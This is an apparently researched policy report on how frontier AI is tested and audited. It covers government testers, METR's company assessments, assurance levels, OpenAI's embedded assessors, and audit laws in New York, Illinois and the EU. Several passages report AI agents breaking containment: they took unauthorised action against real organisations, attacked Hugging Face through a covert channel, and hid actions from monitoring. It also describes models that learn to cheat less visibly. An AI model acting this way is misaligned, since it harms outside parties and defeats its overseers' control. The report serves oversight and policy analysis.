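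American officials have reportedly also tried to control the order of testing. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The reported request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior official said that they were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the account when Kelly published it. METR, a private group, still published an evaluation of Opus 5.5 on launch day, in partnership with Anthropic.

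The order matters because AISI publishes much of what it finds, while CAISI has stopped doing so. If the American review takes up all the time before a launch, the public may learn nothing from a government tester until the model is on sale. AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for access.

State governments may add testers of their own. Engadget reported on 10 November 2026 that New York State planned to test AI models.

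Testing can itself cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents under test at AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened its security and, in October, published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack. Boiler certifiers can test with cold water, which releases little energy if the metal fails, but testers of hacking ability have no equally safe substitute. They need strong containment as well as skilled staff, which adds to the cost of every new testing body.

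### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model?

Testing a model may not show whether it is safe, even if the testers have unlimited time and access. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model's safety depends on who uses it and for what. In their main example, a marketing department and a fraudster could both ask a model for the same persuasive email, because the harmful part may be a link that the sender adds later. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. They concluded that most protection against misuse has to be outside the model, in places such as email filters. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extended the argument and compared a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes.

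If they are right, the engineering precedents are a poor guide to testing AI models. Inspectors could set a working pressure for a boiler because it has a single use, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent limit.

Defenders of testing can reply that ability is more a property of the model itself than safety is. If skilled testers cannot get dangerous help out of a model, even with its safeguards removed, the user's intentions matter much less. AISI published a template for arguments of this kind in 2024. But the reply works only while models lack the ability to give such help. OpenAI cannot use it for Astra's hacking skills, so it has to rely on refusals, monitoring and restricted access, which depend heavily on the circumstances of use.

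The email example also assumes that a person supplies the bad intention. In AISI's simulations, nobody asked Astra to attack anything outside its assignment. A model that acts for hours with little supervision can cause harm through its own choices, so testing those choices tests the model. Narayanan and Kapoor are still partly right, because the conduct also depended on the instructions: a clearer one cut the rate from 60 in 499 to 2 in 500.

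The objection does not rule out a narrower approval, in which an assessor could examine a model together with its safeguards, tools and permitted users, and approve that combination for a stated purpose. OpenAI already treats access this way when it gives vetted security specialists a more permissive version of Astra than it gives the public. Like the audit findings that Brundage and colleagues propose, the approval would lapse when any part of the combination changed. It would mean little for a model whose weights anyone can download.

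Kapoor's later work is about testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. He told the Associated Press that earlier methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could do that and still make a huge mistake along the way, which only someone who examined every step would notice. Examining every step is slow, and SecureBio had four days for its testing.

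## Auditing the AI company: embedded evaluators and assurance levels

SecureBio and the other outside testers of GPT-6 Astra examined a model that OpenAI was about to release. Such tests do not cover models still in development, and in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. Some assessors therefore examine the whole developer, including the models its staff use internally, how staff supervise those models, and how managers make decisions. This requires much deeper access than a release test, and the companies decide how much to give.

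### A breach by an unreleased model

OpenAI was testing an internal model's hacking ability by running many copies of it as autonomous agents when the agents escaped from their isolated environment. They found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face over several days, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. thezvi writes in *AI #179 Part 1* that OpenAI had lowered the model's safeguards against hacking for the test and took a week to realise what had happened. OpenAI has since permanently deactivated the model. In November California sued the company. The state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

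Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the breach on site at OpenAI. OpenAI first gave them two days and later invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had too much material to read themselves in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' analyses often left out key details or were wrong or overconfident. The investigation nevertheless gave the public its only independent account of the breach from inside OpenAI.

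Brundage and colleagues had warned in January of what they call an abstraction error, in which an assessor is right about a product but wrong about the company that makes it. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's main chatbot is well controlled, even though an internal tool with wider permissions is not. A company might also protect its public service carefully but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors look at the models, the computing hardware and how the company is run.

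METR reached a similar view when it concluded that tests before release could not tell whether a model had few faults or was hiding them. In October 2026 METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* set out three subjects on which the public needs evidence from inside the companies:

- **Alignment.** Assessors would analyse incidents inside the company, and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. A developer that penalises a model each time it catches the model cheating may teach it to cheat less visibly.
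- **Control.** Assessors would ask whether the company's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Acceleration.** Assessors would estimate how much the use of AI speeds up the development of better AI.

None of these can be settled by questioning a finished model. The answers are in training records, monitoring logs and the knowledge of staff.

### Four levels of assurance

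Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor can know about a company. The levels help readers tell apart two reports of no serious problem when one auditor spent three weeks using a model from outside and the other spent a year inside the company. Because the levels don't rate the company itself, a high level can accompany a very poor verdict.

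| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | When it could be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, used from outside; its written reasoning; some internal documents about it | Most of what the company says | Already, in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems without their safeguards; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff in several departments | That the samples represent the rest, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
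| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their internal workings; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and surprise visits | Very little, apart from well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

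The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They think every frontier developer should have at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced ones should soon move up to AAL-2. AAL-4 would suit a treaty in which each side must assume the other might cheat, such as one between the United States and China.

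If a company claims that its monitoring covers every AI agent it runs internally, what an auditor could say about that claim depends on the assurance level.

**AAL-1.** The auditor reads the company's description of its monitoring and interviews a few key people, so the auditor could report only that the documents are consistent with the claim. The audit covers one system, usually a public product. If the company had forgotten about an experimental agent on one team's computers, the auditor would have no way to find it.

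At **AAL-2**, the auditor can pick runs from the company's logs and look for a matching monitoring record. Suppose the company logged 100,000 agent runs in a month, and the auditor checks 300 at random and finds that all had a monitor. The calculation used earlier for aircraft software then gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 1 per cent on the share of unmonitored runs, so up to about 1,000 logged runs might still have gone unmonitored. The larger weakness is that the sample can't include an agent missing from the logs, however many runs the auditor checks. Interviews help because an engineer may mention an agent missing from the official list.

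**AAL-3.** The auditor can also compare the logs with the company's records of computing use. If the company's chips supplied 50 million hours of work in a month and the logs account for 49.5 million, any unlogged agents used at most half a million hours, though that could still run many agents. This comparison works only if the records of computing use are accurate. The auditor also watches continuously, so it would learn that a team had switched off a monitor soon after it happened.

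At **AAL-4**, the auditor assumes that the company may have falsified those records. The chips would produce their own tamper-evident logs, several independent teams would inspect the buildings without warning, and employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing. The auditor could then say that the claim holds even if managers had tried to conceal an agent. Much of the technology this requires does not exist in usable form.

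At every level, the auditor would also have to test whether the monitors can detect attacks. A company could truthfully say that it monitors every agent and still miss an attack. METR and Redwood, for example, found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

### METR's two rounds of risk assessment

METR has carried out two assessments of companies rather than single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and information on how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on the industry.

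METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR examined whether the companies' internal agents had the means (what harmful actions they could take), the motive (whether they might attempt them) and the opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The July breach fits that forecast, since hundreds of agents acted together against their instructions and OpenAI eventually stopped them, but one incident does not confirm METR's estimate of the risk at all four companies.

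The second assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, went much deeper but covered only Anthropic and only the acceleration of AI research. If AI systems speed up that research enough, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared safeguards. METR received historical data on training methods and computing power, scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. thezvi quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

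METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. METR's best public evidence is an index of test scores, on which Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. It found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new data arrived.

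The result calls for caution because Anthropic built the index itself and METR found the staff's accounts of their own productivity hard to interpret. A finding of rapid progress could alarm regulators but also impress investors, so it isn't obvious which way Anthropic's interests would have pushed the result. However, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her own reading of the findings, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, a question that testing a released model could not have raised.

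Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say which of them rested on hidden evidence. METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

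### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It describes four layers of oversight. The developer monitors risks and sets up internal controls. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. Internal teams address the risks found, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and the response.

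The design is sensible because companies in other industries organise financial controls in a similar way. But three of the four layers are inside the company, so much depends on the outside auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report, while another submitted to months of examination, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so she would gain from stricter definitions, but she is right about the omissions.

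The accord is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as an agreement for the companies to "self-police". It therefore has less force than the laws under which some governments have begun to require audits, and a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the White House. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it in November when it admitted four outside groups.

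### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had separately committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about them, speak directly to employees, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. It adds that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should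 report it. The announcement does not specify how much Accenture may publish. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

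OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. thezvi quotes their terms in detail.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
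| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Samples of the model at several stages, its training attempts and monitoring records | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results and approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
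| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor training and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some lessons, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms give outsiders more than a release test does. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, and Apollo can state how OpenAI's redactions weaken its conclusions. Four months is also much longer than the three days Apollo had with Astra.

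Critics object that the access is far from an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to the NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance the staff Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

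That last rule prevents an assessor from publishing a rumour or a misunderstanding. It could also discourage an employee from sharing bad news, because the company would either confirm the story or learn that someone had told it. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, apparently for sharing information in work with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also had direct experience of how it deals with assessors.

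OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, says it is granting access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true of the subjects in the table, but none of the four includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Anthropic described such checks as the task of embedded evaluators, and they would bring an assessment closer to an audit of the company.

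### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, whereas the Gujarat experiment replaced direct payment with payment from a central pool. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says that the work is too urgent to wait and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. The contract would not qualify for AAL-3, because Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at that level.

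Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help businesses adopt it. A report that Claude was unsafe could hurt a service that Accenture sells. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. Accenture would therefore have a similar conflict if it reviewed OpenAI instead.

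On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on embedded evaluators. They wrote that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, should not belong to one or take direction from one, and should receive no reward that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition, though its size offers some protection. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors in other fields see a threat to independence when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, and Anthropic probably supplies a much smaller share of Accenture's.

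METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, a common background in a field where most of the expertise is inside a few companies.

METR's reliance on access probably matters more than personal ties. In the first assessment, it let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined and withdrawn after a bad result, readers would not have known. METR says it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explained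 that its work depends on strong working relationships with them.

METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve its public report on the industry, although some had that right over earlier evaluations. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May, with access to non-public material, and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic gave METR deeper access in August, so at least one unfavourable review did not end the relationship, though a company under more pressure might react differently.

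Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed OpenAI researchers, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them access. If an assessor holds out for more, the company can invite a less demanding one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts so that assessors don't each have to bargain alone. They also want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

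Embedded evaluators may be more exposed to this pressure than visiting ones, because people who spend months in an office tend to make friends there and adopt its assumptions. Boeing's delegated engineers faced stronger pressure because Boeing paid their salaries. Rotating evaluators between companies would be a reasonable precaution in both cases.

### Insurance, purchasing and the costs

Even without a law, insurers and large buyers could make it expensive for an AI company to refuse an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in procurement, with the strictest rules for health and defence. They also want government contracts to require explicit insurance against AI risks. An insurer could then use an audit's assurance level to decide how much weight to give the result when pricing a policy.

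The Hugging Face breach shows why an insurer might examine the models a developer uses internally as well as the products it sells. If a developer's policy covered damage that its agents did to others, the insurer could face a claim over a model that no customer had ever used. A government department buying a chatbot has less reason to ask about such a model, so purchasing rules would have to mention internal use explicitly. The rules would also not affect a developer that did not want government contracts.

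Some of this market already exists. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, the AI insurer. The offering combines SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects its customers' data, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly tests would catch some changes that an annual audit misses, though developers often update their systems more than once a quarter.

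An assessor who can read training code and unreleased results could leak them, and a thief might find the assessor easier to attack than the developer. Developers that share an auditor may also fear that their methods will reach a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors secure company computers or having them work on site, and letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material. Companies already take similar precautions before a merger. Software that lets an auditor test a model without seeing it, and without the company seeing the tests, has so far worked only on small systems, in trials with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. Until it improves, companies will probably keep removing evidence from reports, as Anthropic did.

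Qualified people are also scarce. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Many of the best candidates own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly but let other team members hold them if they disclosed them. They would also let people who had recently left a developer do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. This is a compromise, since a looser rule would repeat the conflicts of interest seen in accounting, but a stricter one might leave too few auditors.

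Audits could favour both large AI companies and large auditing firms. A company that expects to spend $1 billion on evaluation could easily afford the estimated cost of an AAL-1 audit, but a start-up might not, and Desai warns against making the process so expensive that smaller developers drop out. Brundage and colleagues limit the problem by recommending the more expensive AAL-2 only for the most advanced companies. An auditor of Accenture's size can supply staff that a small non-profit cannot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control the oversight. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor hire smaller specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. That would keep the specialists in business, although the lead auditor would decide which of them to hire.

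## AI audits required by law: New York City's hiring rule and later laws

AI developers can withdraw from the White House accord and their agreements with embedded evaluators, because both are voluntary. Since July 2023, New York City has legally barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. No other government had required bias audits of commercial software before, so the city's experience is the longest available test of such a law. Illinois has since passed an audit law for the largest AI developers, and the European Union has its own rules.

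### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the details. The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or are up for promotion. This includes a program that picks which applicants get an interview, even if a manager makes the final choice, but not one that only transcribes the interview.

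The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the rule, that happens when an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the software, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer still hires the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The auditor normally works from records of how the software has treated real applicants, but can use test data if there are too few records. Employers that use the same software can share an audit if each contributes its own records.

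Before using the software, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give applicants at least ten business days' notice. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

The audit consists mainly of one calculation:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software selects 40 men and 24 women, the women's impact ratio is 24% ÷ 40%, or 0.60. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

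American regulators have long used a rule of thumb for such figures, the four-fifths guideline. If a group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, they treat the gap as a sign of possible discrimination that should be investigated. In the example, the software would have had to select at least 32 women to meet the guideline.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has complied and can keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's rule gives the example of a hypothetical program that scores applicants for "culture fit". A quarter of the Asian women score above the median, compared with three quarters of the Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The rule uses the example to show how to present the figures, and does not require the employer to act on the low ratio.

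The groups in that example have only 12 and 16 members, so chance could explain part of the gap. If three more of the Asian women had scored above the median, their ratio would have doubled to 0.67. For this reason an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool finds good employees. A program that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 with enough applicants, because it would treat every group alike. The audit doesn't have to cover accuracy, age or disability. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) studied the 44 audit reports they could find by early November 2024, and note that some of the auditors who do this work say the audit is not a full evaluation of a hiring tool.

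### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents in late 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They searched the websites of 391 employers and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. They did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

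| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5 per cent of the employers had therefore posted an audit, but the other 95 per cent had not necessarily broken the law. An employer without a posted audit might use no such software, think the law does not apply to it, still be looking for an auditor, or have decided to keep a finished audit private. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Their sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops and warehouses.

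The definition seems to explain many of the missing audits. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Employers make that decision themselves, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging it. A firm that gives an application-scoring program 60 per cent of the weight and the interview 40 per cent needs an audit, but a firm that uses the same program with the weights reversed does not, even though the program is equally biased at both. An employer can avoid the audit by changing the weights or by describing its process differently.

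Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a low impact ratio on a company's website as evidence in a discrimination case. The city's fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a lawsuit could cost much more.

The published results are consistent with this. Of 386 impact ratios in the audits, only nine were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the hiring tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several said clients had paid for audits and then not published them. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but removed it before the students began, and nobody outside the company knows why. The auditors' estimate comes from interviews and could be wrong, but the published audits are probably not a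 fair sample of the tools in use.

### Waiting for complaints

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, although applicants rarely know how an employer weighs a score. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that judged the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department in charge. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

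The department had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public summaries. The department had not used its own procedures for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so even a careful review would have missed the larger problem of companies that had posted nothing.

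Wright and colleagues say the law does not let the department investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller found that it could but rarely did. The Comptroller is probably right, since the department reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints or to look for unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt still expect more structured enforcement. Their firm sells these audits and would gain from it, but they also report the department's refusals. In 2026 the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

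### Hiring laws without audits

Other states have not adopted the audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that bans employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Employers must tell workers that they use AI, but need not hire an auditor. New York City's law requires employers to measure the effect but does not limit it. The Illinois law is stricter as written, but a worker who suspects discrimination has no published figures to start from.

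Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also requires notices but not audits. Its definition of covered software is broader than New York's and includes software whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. An employer there can't blame the software for discrimination, but a court may consider whether the employer tested it for bias, which gives employers a reason to test even though the law doesn't require it.

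### Illinois and the frontier developers

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Senate had passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. The act applies in full only to large frontier developers, which train models with more than 10^26 calculations and, together with their affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million.

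According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), these companies must publish a framework from January 2028 explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally.

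Illinois's frontier AI safety act requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and its internal controls. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the act requires a check for conflicts of interest. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and explain each deviation. The company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

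The act avoids two of the New York law's weaknesses. Computing power and revenue determine coverage, so a developer can't exempt itself by giving a score less weight in its decisions. The act also puts the duty on the company that makes the system. The New York law puts it on employers, who mostly lease the software and, like their auditors, usually lack direct access to the vendor's model or training data.

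The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, which mainly requires it to follow its own framework. A company with a vague framework could comply easily, so the audit falls short of testing whether a model is safe. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and private citizens have no right to sue under it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A company that cared only about money might therefore skip its first audit, but the fines for skipping again would be higher, and it would have to explain the missing audit to its customers and insurers.

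### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants, and requires the maker to assess such a system before selling it. The system must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight, which are much broader than New York's ratio. But under Article 43, most makers of these systems do the assessment themselves.

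Fewer cases involve an outside body approved by a national authority. The maker of a system that identifies people by their faces or other physical features must use one unless it has followed the official technical standards. AI in a product covered by other EU safety laws generally follows that product's existing procedure, which can include an outside check. A maker that substantially changes a high-risk system must repeat the assessment.

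None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028.

General-purpose models have had separate rules since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them but may do so internally. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Tech Policy Press notes specifies when independent assessment is required. Signatories can go without outside evaluators if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

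*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) mentions the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance.

### California's proposals

California's frontier AI law, like New York State's, requires no independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Two other California bills dealt with auditors. One, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that a certificate give the developer a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes the same general model. Under this model, the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and developers opt in to gain public credibility and legal clarity.

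AB 1405, as introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors through which anyone could report an auditor's misconduct. The register would help the state trace bad auditors, but enrollment would not show that an auditor was competent.

### Checks before release and checks every year

The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Standard | Who checks | When | Who can act on a bad result |
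|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring software | A calculation with no pass mark | An independent auditor | Before use, then yearly | The city can fine a missing audit; a low ratio matters only under other laws |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The act and the developer's own framework | An independent auditor | Yearly from 2028 | The attorney general, through the courts |
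| EU, high-risk systems | Makers | Requirements in the AI Act | Usually the maker, sometimes an approved body | Before sale and after major changes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | National authorities, which can order a system off the market |
| EU, code of practice | Developers that sign it | The code and the developer's own framework | Outside evaluators in specified cases | Mainly before release | The European Commission, under the AI Act |

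In October 2026 News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* described mandatory AI audits as something that California and dozens of countries want. A New York law had already required audits for three years, but it covers hiring software. Illinois has required an audit of frontier developers but will not enforce this until 2028. As of November 2026, none of the rules in the table requires every frontier developer to let outsiders test a model before release.

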